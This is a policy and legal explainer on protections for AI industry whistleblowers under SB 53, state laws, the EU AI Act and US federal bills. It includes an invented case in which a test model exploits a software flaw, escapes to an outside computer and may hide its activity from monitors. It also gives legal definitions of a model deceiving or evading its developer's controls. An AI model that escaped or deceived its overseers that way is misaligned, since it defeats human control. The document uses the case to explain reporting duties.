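*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for risk governance was 20%. The study rated written commitments rather than practice, so some of these companies may have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention.

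An outside reviewer can do similar work with more independence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible review in which the company hires a reviewer, such as an accounting firm working with a firm that tests AI models. The reviewer turns the safety framework into specific checks, reads internal documents, interviews staff, and reports to the board and senior management. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews by 2025.

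The interviews matter most to a worried employee. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers, but they also warn that staff may censor themselves. A reviewer who interviews only the three people who worked on a test can hardly conceal which of them complained. Interviewing 20 people, some chosen at random, and reporting the findings without names would make a complaint harder to trace to one person.

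Whether a review would catch the skipped test depends on how the review is designed. In the least ambitious version that Homewood and colleagues outline, the reviewer looks only at material such as organisation charts and public documents, and would almost certainly miss the skipped test. The company also delays nothing if the reviewer finds a breach. In the more ambitious versions, the reviewer conducts interviews every 12 months, and the company delays some decisions until it complies in key areas. But an annual review could still come months after the release, so the engineer would need one before each major launch.

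Companies have legitimate worries about letting reviewers in, since reviewers cost money, take up staff time and may leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and not letting anyone remove sensitive documents.

### Help from outside the company

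AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even inside the company. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Because most people report internally first, they would account for most retaliation cases even if doing so carried no extra risk. But a company cannot easily punish an employee for a confidential report to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. The Supreme Court has also held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only to their employer.

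AIWI offers or arranges several kinds of help:

- The Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialised non-profits and lawyers who work without charge.
- Third Opinion lets an insider put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together, without revealing confidential information.
- Defense Grants give whistleblowers financial support.
- AIWI also publishes guidance on digital privacy.

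Two former technology entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, lead AIWI, which began in 2024. A long-established German charity, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, hosts it. When AIWI describes itself in its review of OpenAI's policy, it names this host but no donors, so an insider who cares who funds a grant may want to ask. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

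The engineer has two weeks until the release, so she would need to move quickly. She should start with the privacy guidance and use her own phone, because her employer may monitor her work phone. Next she should find a lawyer through the Contact Hub and show the lawyer her employment contract, equity terms and confidentiality agreement. The lawyer can tell her which law might protect her and which documents she may safely keep. Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google shows why she should ask about this early.

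If she still doubts her reading of the tests, she can use Third Opinion. She could ask how many clean runs would show that a dangerous result was noise, without naming the model or describing its output. Her case would be stronger if an expert answered "far more than a handful", while an expert who agreed with her managers might keep her from risking her career over a mistake.

She should choose between the company's channel and an outside authority only after that. The lawyer may advise using both, so that the company has a chance to run the missing tests and she does not depend on its goodwill. She should ask about a defence grant before she sends either report, because if she applies only after being dismissed, her savings may run out before the application is decided.

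## Whistleblower laws in force in American states and the European Union

In 2024, a lawyer could have offered the engineer little help, because California protected employees who reported illegal conduct and she had found only a danger. Her position improved on 1 January 2026, when the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act lets some employees report a grave danger even when it involves no illegal conduct. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies, so skipping a test can now be a violation that any employee may report. The second change is probably more useful to most staff.

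### Breaches that any employee may report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A frontier developer that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

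A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

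Any employee, whatever their role, may report a breach of these duties to a government agency and be protected by section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. This is California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place for staff outside safety roles. Suppose the engineer works for a large frontier developer whose framework requires another round of tests after a dangerous result. If her managers skip that round, the company breaks state law, and she can report it without persuading anyone that the model is dangerous. A company could avoid such breaches by writing a vaguer framework, but if it weakens an existing one, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

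### Dangers that only covered employees may report

Covered employees may also report the danger itself. They are the employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", in the wording FindLaw reproduces. A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, harm following the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

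Nobody knows how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The Labor Code's wording favours the broader reading, because it covers a theft of model weights that damages only property, whereas companies have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Our engineer should qualify under either reading, because she tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but a court might have to decide whether a colleague who maintains the servers does.

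A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that what her company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

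- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a risk is large enough, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, therefore overstated the difficulty when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show this. The act sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. The biological attack in the engineer's case easily meets the size requirement, but a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance of it is "material". It should count as material, because engineers design dams and aircraft around much smaller chances of disaster.

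The act's restrictions on the kind of harm are harder to defend. Suppose an employee finds that criminals can direct a model to shut down hospitals. The act does not cover this danger, however many patients might die, because people would direct the cyberattack. Nor does it cover the danger that a model's bad advice might kill 500 people one at a time, since those deaths would not come from a single incident. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still killed people.

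### Where a covered employee can take a danger

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because another part of the act lets the Attorney General forward covered employees' reports to the federal government. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", so an employee who wants to testify at a Senate hearing, as William Saunders did, should get legal advice first.

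The list does not include journalists, even when the danger is imminent. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their incident reports there. An employee can still report a breach of the law to the office because it is a government agency.

Covered employees may use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The state must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during its initial review, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. California's SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Institute for Law & AI says that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements, which is not quite right for the hotline.

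A bigger worry is what the Attorney General would do with a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. In the 1981 survey of civil servants, the most common motive for reporting was the belief that it would achieve something. A sensible lawyer would therefore look for a breach of the framework or a false statement to report alongside the danger.

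### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Every month, they must update the employee who made the report on the investigation and what they have done in response, according to the text on FindLaw. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

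This goes further than OpenAI's policy, which does not guarantee that a safety concern reaches the board. But the channel could be too slow for an engineer with two weeks until a release, since the directors might not see her report for almost three months.

The act requires only a "reasonable" process and does not say who should run it, so company lawyers or senior executives can handle reports despite their conflicts of interest. It also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report.

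Under SB 53, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that she has found a danger, but the act forbids retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for the belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a sincere but careless employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punished her.

### Going to court

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. Older law gives the same advantage to other employees who report violations.

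SB 53's burden of proof could decide cases that now come down to one person's word against another's. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him over his security memo. OpenAI, which had objected to a document he shared, denies this. If SB 53 had applied in 2024 and the memo had qualified as a protected disclosure, Aschenbrenner would have had to show that it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed strong evidence that it would have fired him over the shared document alone.

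A covered employee can also ask a judge for a quick order stopping the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing would scare the employee's colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

Luskin finds the other remedies weak. SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and it does not stop companies from enforcing private arbitration agreements. The Institute for Law & AI, however, reads the act as extending California's existing remedies, including damages, to people who report catastrophic dangers. Luskin also says that California employees can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. A dismissed safety engineer could therefore probably recover her lost pay, though the first to try may face high legal fees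 to establish that right.

The state can penalize a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework or concealing an incident, but only up to $10,000 for retaliating against the employee who reports it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. Private lawsuits are therefore the main deterrent to retaliation, and many employees will not want to sue a former employer in such a small industry.

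### How the bill became narrower

The July 2025 version of SB 53 drew on the recommendations of Governor Newsom's expert working group, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Early drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows the July version also required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

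The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September replaced the broad list of whistleblowers with "covered employees". The final act also dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended narrowing who qualifies for protection. He said companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that if too many people were protected, a very high number "might take advantage of this in an unfair way". The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the final limits "concerning".

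SB 53 protects reports to the company itself and to public authorities, but not to the press, which weakens Gandhi's argument. A contractor who writes to the Attorney General does not make a trade secret public. Officials may waste time on some bad reports, but the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with those. The law gave companies limits on both who can receive protected reports and who can make them, although the first limit would have met most of their concern about secrets.

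It isn't clear who asked for which of the late changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had taken part. His staff acknowledged that he had held talks with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before publicly supporting the bill.

Since 2022, New York's section 740 has protected reports of unsafe practices that break no law, and federal civil servants have had such protection for decades, though Wiener called the act the first he knew of to provide it. Under the act, a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before anything happens, so the text does not support the Public Press's claim that employees generally have no protection until somebody has come to harm. Several kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but those definitions determine who is a covered employee and what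 the company must report.

### Which companies the compute threshold reaches

All of this applies only if the employer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, only two companies were publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Anthropic had told the academic Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model was below the threshold but that future models would be much bigger.

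Many of those later models also fell below the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that "in many cases they used considerably less", and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the two measures are comparable.

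Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote only about most models, and a reply to backslashN's post argues that Anthropic's largest may well exceed the threshold. If one does, Anthropic's covered employees can also report a catastrophic danger from its smaller models, because the whistleblower section refers to "foundation models" of any size.

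Everyone else has a gap in protection when they report problems with smaller models. The framework and the published risk assessments are mandatory only for frontier models, meaning those trained with more computing than the threshold. If managers skip a test on a powerful model below the threshold, they may have broken no duty, and a salesperson who reports them may have no protection. She would have a case if the company had falsely told the public that it had followed its framework for that model.

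An employee may not know how much computing her company has used, and the act does not appear to protect her if she is reasonably mistaken about whether it is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must either display a notice of covered employees' rights at work or send them one each year, so a company that does either probably considers itself a frontier developer.

The threshold may soon change. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), treated the question of which companies the act should cover as still open. On 7 December, California legislators introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). A lower threshold would cover more companies, but it could also become outdated as training gets more efficient. It would be simpler to protect whistleblowers at any company that develops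 general AI models, as New York and Illinois in effect do by protecting workers in every industry.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers. In May 2025, the bill still included its own ban on retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will instead rely on its existing law to cover AI staff.

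Workers may have lost little when the clause was dropped, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It protects contractors and former employees, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. It also covers people who report a problem as part of their job (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740*, 2022), which matters to a tester whose job is to find dangerous behaviour. Workers will be able to report a breach of the RAISE Act under the same section, because it will be a violation of law. Unlike SB 53, however, section 740 does not require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates.

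Illinois has combined the two approaches. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of a covered employee, casualty threshold and anonymous channel, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients.

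The narrow definitions matter less in Illinois because its general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who in good faith reports "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. The employee may report to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member, and the law sets no minimum number of people at risk. SB 315 also adds a sentence to that law that forbids retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI act. The rest of the section generally specifies who must receive a disclosure, but this sentence does not, so read literally it could protect an employee who tells a reporter that her company concealed an incident. No court has ruled on that reading, so relying on it would be risky.

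The Illinois law creates no right to sue, so a dismissed employee would need to use the older Whistleblower Act. Its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million after that, cover concealed incidents and framework violations but not retaliation. Companies don't need to have a framework until 2028, so employees will have fewer violations to report in the first year. The law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The legislature meant to keep covered employees' reports out of public records, but the exemption refers to section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

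Connecticut's version, in force since 1 October 2026, is the weakest of the four. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) caps the penalty at $1,000 per violation and gives large developers until 1 January 2027 to open an anonymous channel. The legislature's research office, in its *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), describes the section as a ban on punishing whistleblowers. But the text bans rules, policies and contracts that allow such punishment, so a manager who dismisses someone without citing a policy might argue that the section does not apply.

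### The European route

European law focuses on reports of violations of the EU's AI Act rather than reports of dangers. In late November 2025, the European Commission opened an online reporting tool at its AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such models can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A contractor whom California's law does not cover can therefore report to the AI Office if his client sells such models in Europe.

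Whistleblowers can write to the AI Office in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The European Commission says a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

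The timetable is too slow for an urgent warning, since 14 working days is nearly three weeks and the engineer's release is two weeks away. But the AI Office can do much more with a report than California's Attorney General can with a warning of danger. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases it can ask for a model's withdrawal. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A later EU law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not delay these powers. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

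During the reporting tool's first eight months, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on the AI Office's promise of confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a matter that EU whistleblower law already covered, such as product safety or privacy. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, but SB 53 does not. Such protection would help in San Francisco, where the Institute for Law & AI observes that both members of a couple often work in AI.

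A directive takes effect through each country's own legislation, so an employee in Berlin would sue under German law and one in Paris under French law. Procedures and compensation can differ. A country whose statute lists the EU laws it covers may need to add the AI Act to that list. An employee should check this with a local lawyer before giving up her anonymity. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, so a report about an older model may describe conduct that is not yet a violation.

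### One escape and four people

In another invented case, a large frontier developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model in December 2026. The model is above the compute threshold and is not supposed to have internet access. It finds a flaw in the test software, reaches a computer outside the company and runs code there for 40 minutes before staff shut it down. Nobody is hurt. Managers record the incident as a configuration error and keep to the launch date.

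Four people know about the escape, but the company may not have to report it. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. If the model hid its activity from the company's monitors, the escape might count as deception, provided that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe and the test was not designed to elicit such behaviour. The company would then have 15 days to report it.

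| Person | Can she or he report the danger? | Can she or he report a breach of law? | Who may receive a protected report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer, California | Yes, if she reasonably believes it could lead to a catastrophe | Yes | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague who can investigate; for breaches, any government agency |
| Salesperson, California | No | Yes | A government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate |
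| Contractor, California | No | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | Nobody under state whistleblower law |
| Employee, France | Only if it amounts to a breach of EU law | Yes | The AI Office or another competent authority, or the employer's own channel |

The safety engineer is in the best position of the three Californians. Evading the developer's control is one of the listed kinds of catastrophic risk, but an escape that lasted 40 minutes and did no harm is not a catastrophe. She should explain what a similar escape could do with more time or a more capable model. Her case would be much stronger if her managers had refused to fix the flaw, because the danger would then be ongoing.

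The salesperson heard about the escape over lunch. If she reports it only as a danger, SB 53 does not protect her, because assessing such risks is not her job. But if her manager tells her to assure a bank that none of the company's models has ever escaped from a test, that could be a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. She may report it to an agency if she reasonably believes it breaks the law. She might have better evidence of this violation than the engineer, since the false assurance is in her own sales material.

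The contractor ran the test and has the logs, and he has the least protection. Anybody may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not stop the company from ending his contract if he does. He could give his evidence to the safety engineer through normal work channels and let her make the report. If he had worked full-time and long-term for this one company, he could argue in court that he was really an employee. In New York he would not need that argument, because section 740 covers independent contractors.

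The fourth person works in the company's Paris office. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, so she may be able to describe the escape as a breach. The company could reply that these duties apply to models on the European market and that this one is unreleased. It would help her to find out whether the company tested a model already on sale with the same faulty software. If it did, the AI Office would have a product to examine, and she could answer its questions anonymously.

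SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not protect any of the three Californians if they go to a newspaper. The Paris employee might be protected in the exceptional cases that OpenAI's policy for European staff mentions.

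## Federal bills and the design of a whistleblower office

A contractor who holds logs of a model's escape has almost no protection in California, but would have some under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the US Senate. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, with no computing threshold and no minimum number of casualties. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

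### What insiders could report

The bill protects a person who reasonably believes that she is reporting any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a lapse in security that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

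Courts already apply the words "substantial and specific" to federal employees' warnings, but an engineer who fears a one-in-a-hundred chance of a biological attack would still not know whether that is likely enough to qualify. Unlike SB 53, the bill would cover a warning that criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals.

Read literally, the bill protects reports that a company has responded badly to a danger, but not necessarily reports of the danger itself. The engineer meets this requirement because her managers skipped a round of safety tests. A colleague who tells his manager about an alarming result within minutes of seeing it might not, because nobody has yet failed to respond. A court might refuse to let an employer punish him for reporting so quickly, but Congress could avoid the question by adding a few words.

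The security clause would have fit the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo warned that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's models. He would not have needed to show that weak security was illegal or that a theft would hurt anyone.

An insider could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, but journalists are not on the list. She could also tell a supervisor, or anyone else at the company she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem, but she would not have to do this before going to the government.

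The bill protects only a "lawful act". Federal trade secrets law does not shield a person who reports a danger that breaks no law, so a company might argue that the engineer acted unlawfully when she handed over her test results, and that the bill therefore does not protect her. The bill has no trade secrets clause that would settle the question. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill covers more people and more kinds of disclosure than California's act while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. The list of recipients supports the claim about employers' interests, since a report to a regulator does not reveal a secret to a competitor.

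### How a punished insider could sue

An insider who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, which would follow a procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000. That procedure divides the burden of proof much as SB 53 does. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill generally gives an employee three years from learning the facts to sue, but she must first file a complaint, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that. If she spends four months looking for another job before she calls a lawyer, she might lose her claim. If the department is slow, an employee who files on the ninetieth day will have been out of work for nine months before she can go to court.

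If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The amount depends heavily on whether the court counts equity as pay. Suppose the engineer earned $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in equity, and won her case a year after her dismissal. Double back pay would be $600,000 if only the salary counted, and $2 million if the equity counted too.

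No contract could waive these rights, and no agreement could force a whistleblower into arbitration before she used them. The bill would therefore have made the waiver and arbitration terms in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers unenforceable against claims under it. But the papers' ban on publicly disparaging the company would largely have remained in force, because the bill does not protect public criticism.

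### The defence bill amendment and the House draft

*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, lists Grassley's bill as still in committee. MeriTalk named Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as the leaders of the House version, H.R. 3460.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted protections nearly identical to those in the 2025 bill as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

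The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee published its own on 16 June (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*). Senators submitted amendments on 24 June, according to the Congressional Record. Submission only puts an amendment on file. The Senate would still have to adopt it, and negotiators from both chambers would have to keep it in the final compromise. The amendment's last confirmed stage is submission in June, though Sayidali and colleagues still treated it as pending on 20 August.

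Obernolte also wrote the third measure, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is a discussion draft dated 2 June. Section 113 copies most of Grassley's text, including the protection for contractors, the complaint process, double back pay and the ban on waivers. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, leaving out dangers and security lapses.

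The draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the civil service law. This might restore protection for warnings about dangers, because one of those paragraphs covers warnings of a substantial and specific danger. A company would argue that the paragraphs apply only to federal employees. An insider's lawyer would argue that the phrase would then have almost no effect in a section written for AI companies. Insiders should not have to risk their careers on which reading prevails.

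The draft would require large developers to be audited on whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which would give private employees some new violations to report. The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 does not list the licensed private auditors among the people who may receive a protected report, although they might be the first outsiders able to check it.

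The draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". California probably could not enforce much of SB 53, so a safety engineer there could lose her right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, without gaining a clear federal right to replace it. General whistleblower laws such as New York's should remain enforceable because they do not single out AI.

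A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) had objected to this kind of bargain six months earlier. The signatories strongly supported Grassley's bill but called federal whistleblower protections "in no way a fair exchange" for overriding state AI laws. They argued that without those laws, employees would have fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement. Their argument seems right for any deal that removes state duties without creating equally strong federal ones.

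According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. The sponsors' summary, as relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, incident reports and risk frameworks but does not mention whistleblowers. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that a month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models.

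### Support for Grassley's bill and the gaps in it

The 22 groups that endorsed the bill in June 2025 included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and Encode AI. In a letter quoted by Senator Grassley's office, they wrote that past disclosures by technology workers were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". The Institute for Law & AI judged that the bill met almost all of the institute's criteria for a good AI whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, told Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* podcast that he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill, and that the strongest criticism one could make was that it did not go far enough.

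An employer could reasonably object that the bill goes too far. It defines AI so broadly that it reaches thousands of companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. An employee who expects a bad performance review could mention an AI danger to his manager and then claim that the review was retaliation. The company would win if he had no reasonable basis for the warning, or if it could prove that the review would have been just as bad without the warning, but it would first have to pay lawyers to make its case.

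Much of the published criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to be stronger. Sayidali and colleagues object that the bill would help an insider only after she had spoken. A confidentiality agreement can frighten her into silence even if no court would enforce it, because she may not know it is unenforceable. They want Congress to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that the 2024 complaint against OpenAI was based on. Under that rule, imposing such an agreement is itself a violation.

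They also want the bill to include a sentence stating that taking back equity is retaliation. The bill already forbids an employer to discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment, which might be enough. But adding the sentence is an easy way to spare someone like Daniel Kokotajlo years of litigation over the point.

The bill also leaves gaps in protection for outside testers. It defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, but AI companies often give academics and volunteer testers access without paying them. A company could cut off a volunteer who reported a danger, and the volunteer would have no claim under the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill could leave out employees who report violations of state AI laws and evaluators under contract. An evaluator's own firm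 may pay her salary, so the AI company might not count as her employer even if it made her firm remove her from the project.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin argues that the bill should cover breaches of a company's own safety rules, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. The employees who described that testing might have struggled to name a specific danger, since rushed tests mainly leave people unsure what the dangers are. Such a clause would be more useful as an addition to the danger test than as a substitute for it, but it would not have protected those employees for talking to a newspaper.

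### Thirty famous whistleblowers

None of these measures would set up an office to receive and investigate insiders' warnings. The Department of Labor would decide whether a company had punished an employee, not whether its model was dangerous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) considers how to design an office that would take tips about the whole AI industry and reward and protect the people who send them.

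The researchers drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was unclear, they left the field open, so many of their results are ranges. Retaliation occurred in at least 17 cases and possibly 20 (57–67%).

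| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower was an insider | At least 90% |
| A moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
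| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties with a middle or senior job at a very large organisation. Two were outsiders, so they would not count as whistleblowers under Near and Miceli's definition: Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility, and Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

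The wrongdoing was usually still going on, and it lasted a median of three years in cases where its length is known. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That may be soon enough to stop a long-running fraud, but it could be too late for the engineer, who has two weeks.

These figures cannot show what makes people speak, because everyone in the sample spoke. Suppose 100 employees know about a fraud and ten report it, nine of whom have a moral motive. If 81 of the 90 who kept quiet have the same motive, it is equally common in both groups and cannot explain why only some spoke. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent, but found too little to publish separately.

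The sample also leaves out whistleblowers who failed, and it favours famous ones. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on a list of notable ones, so the 13% figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. Retaliation may be overrepresented because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet correction.

Beri and Baker point out that other research found similar patterns without relying on famous cases. A British study also found that whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients over time. In a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives, even though a successful case could bring a large reward. These studies make it less likely that fame distorted those two findings, but they don't solve the main problem, because the pharmaceutical study also included only people who had come forward.

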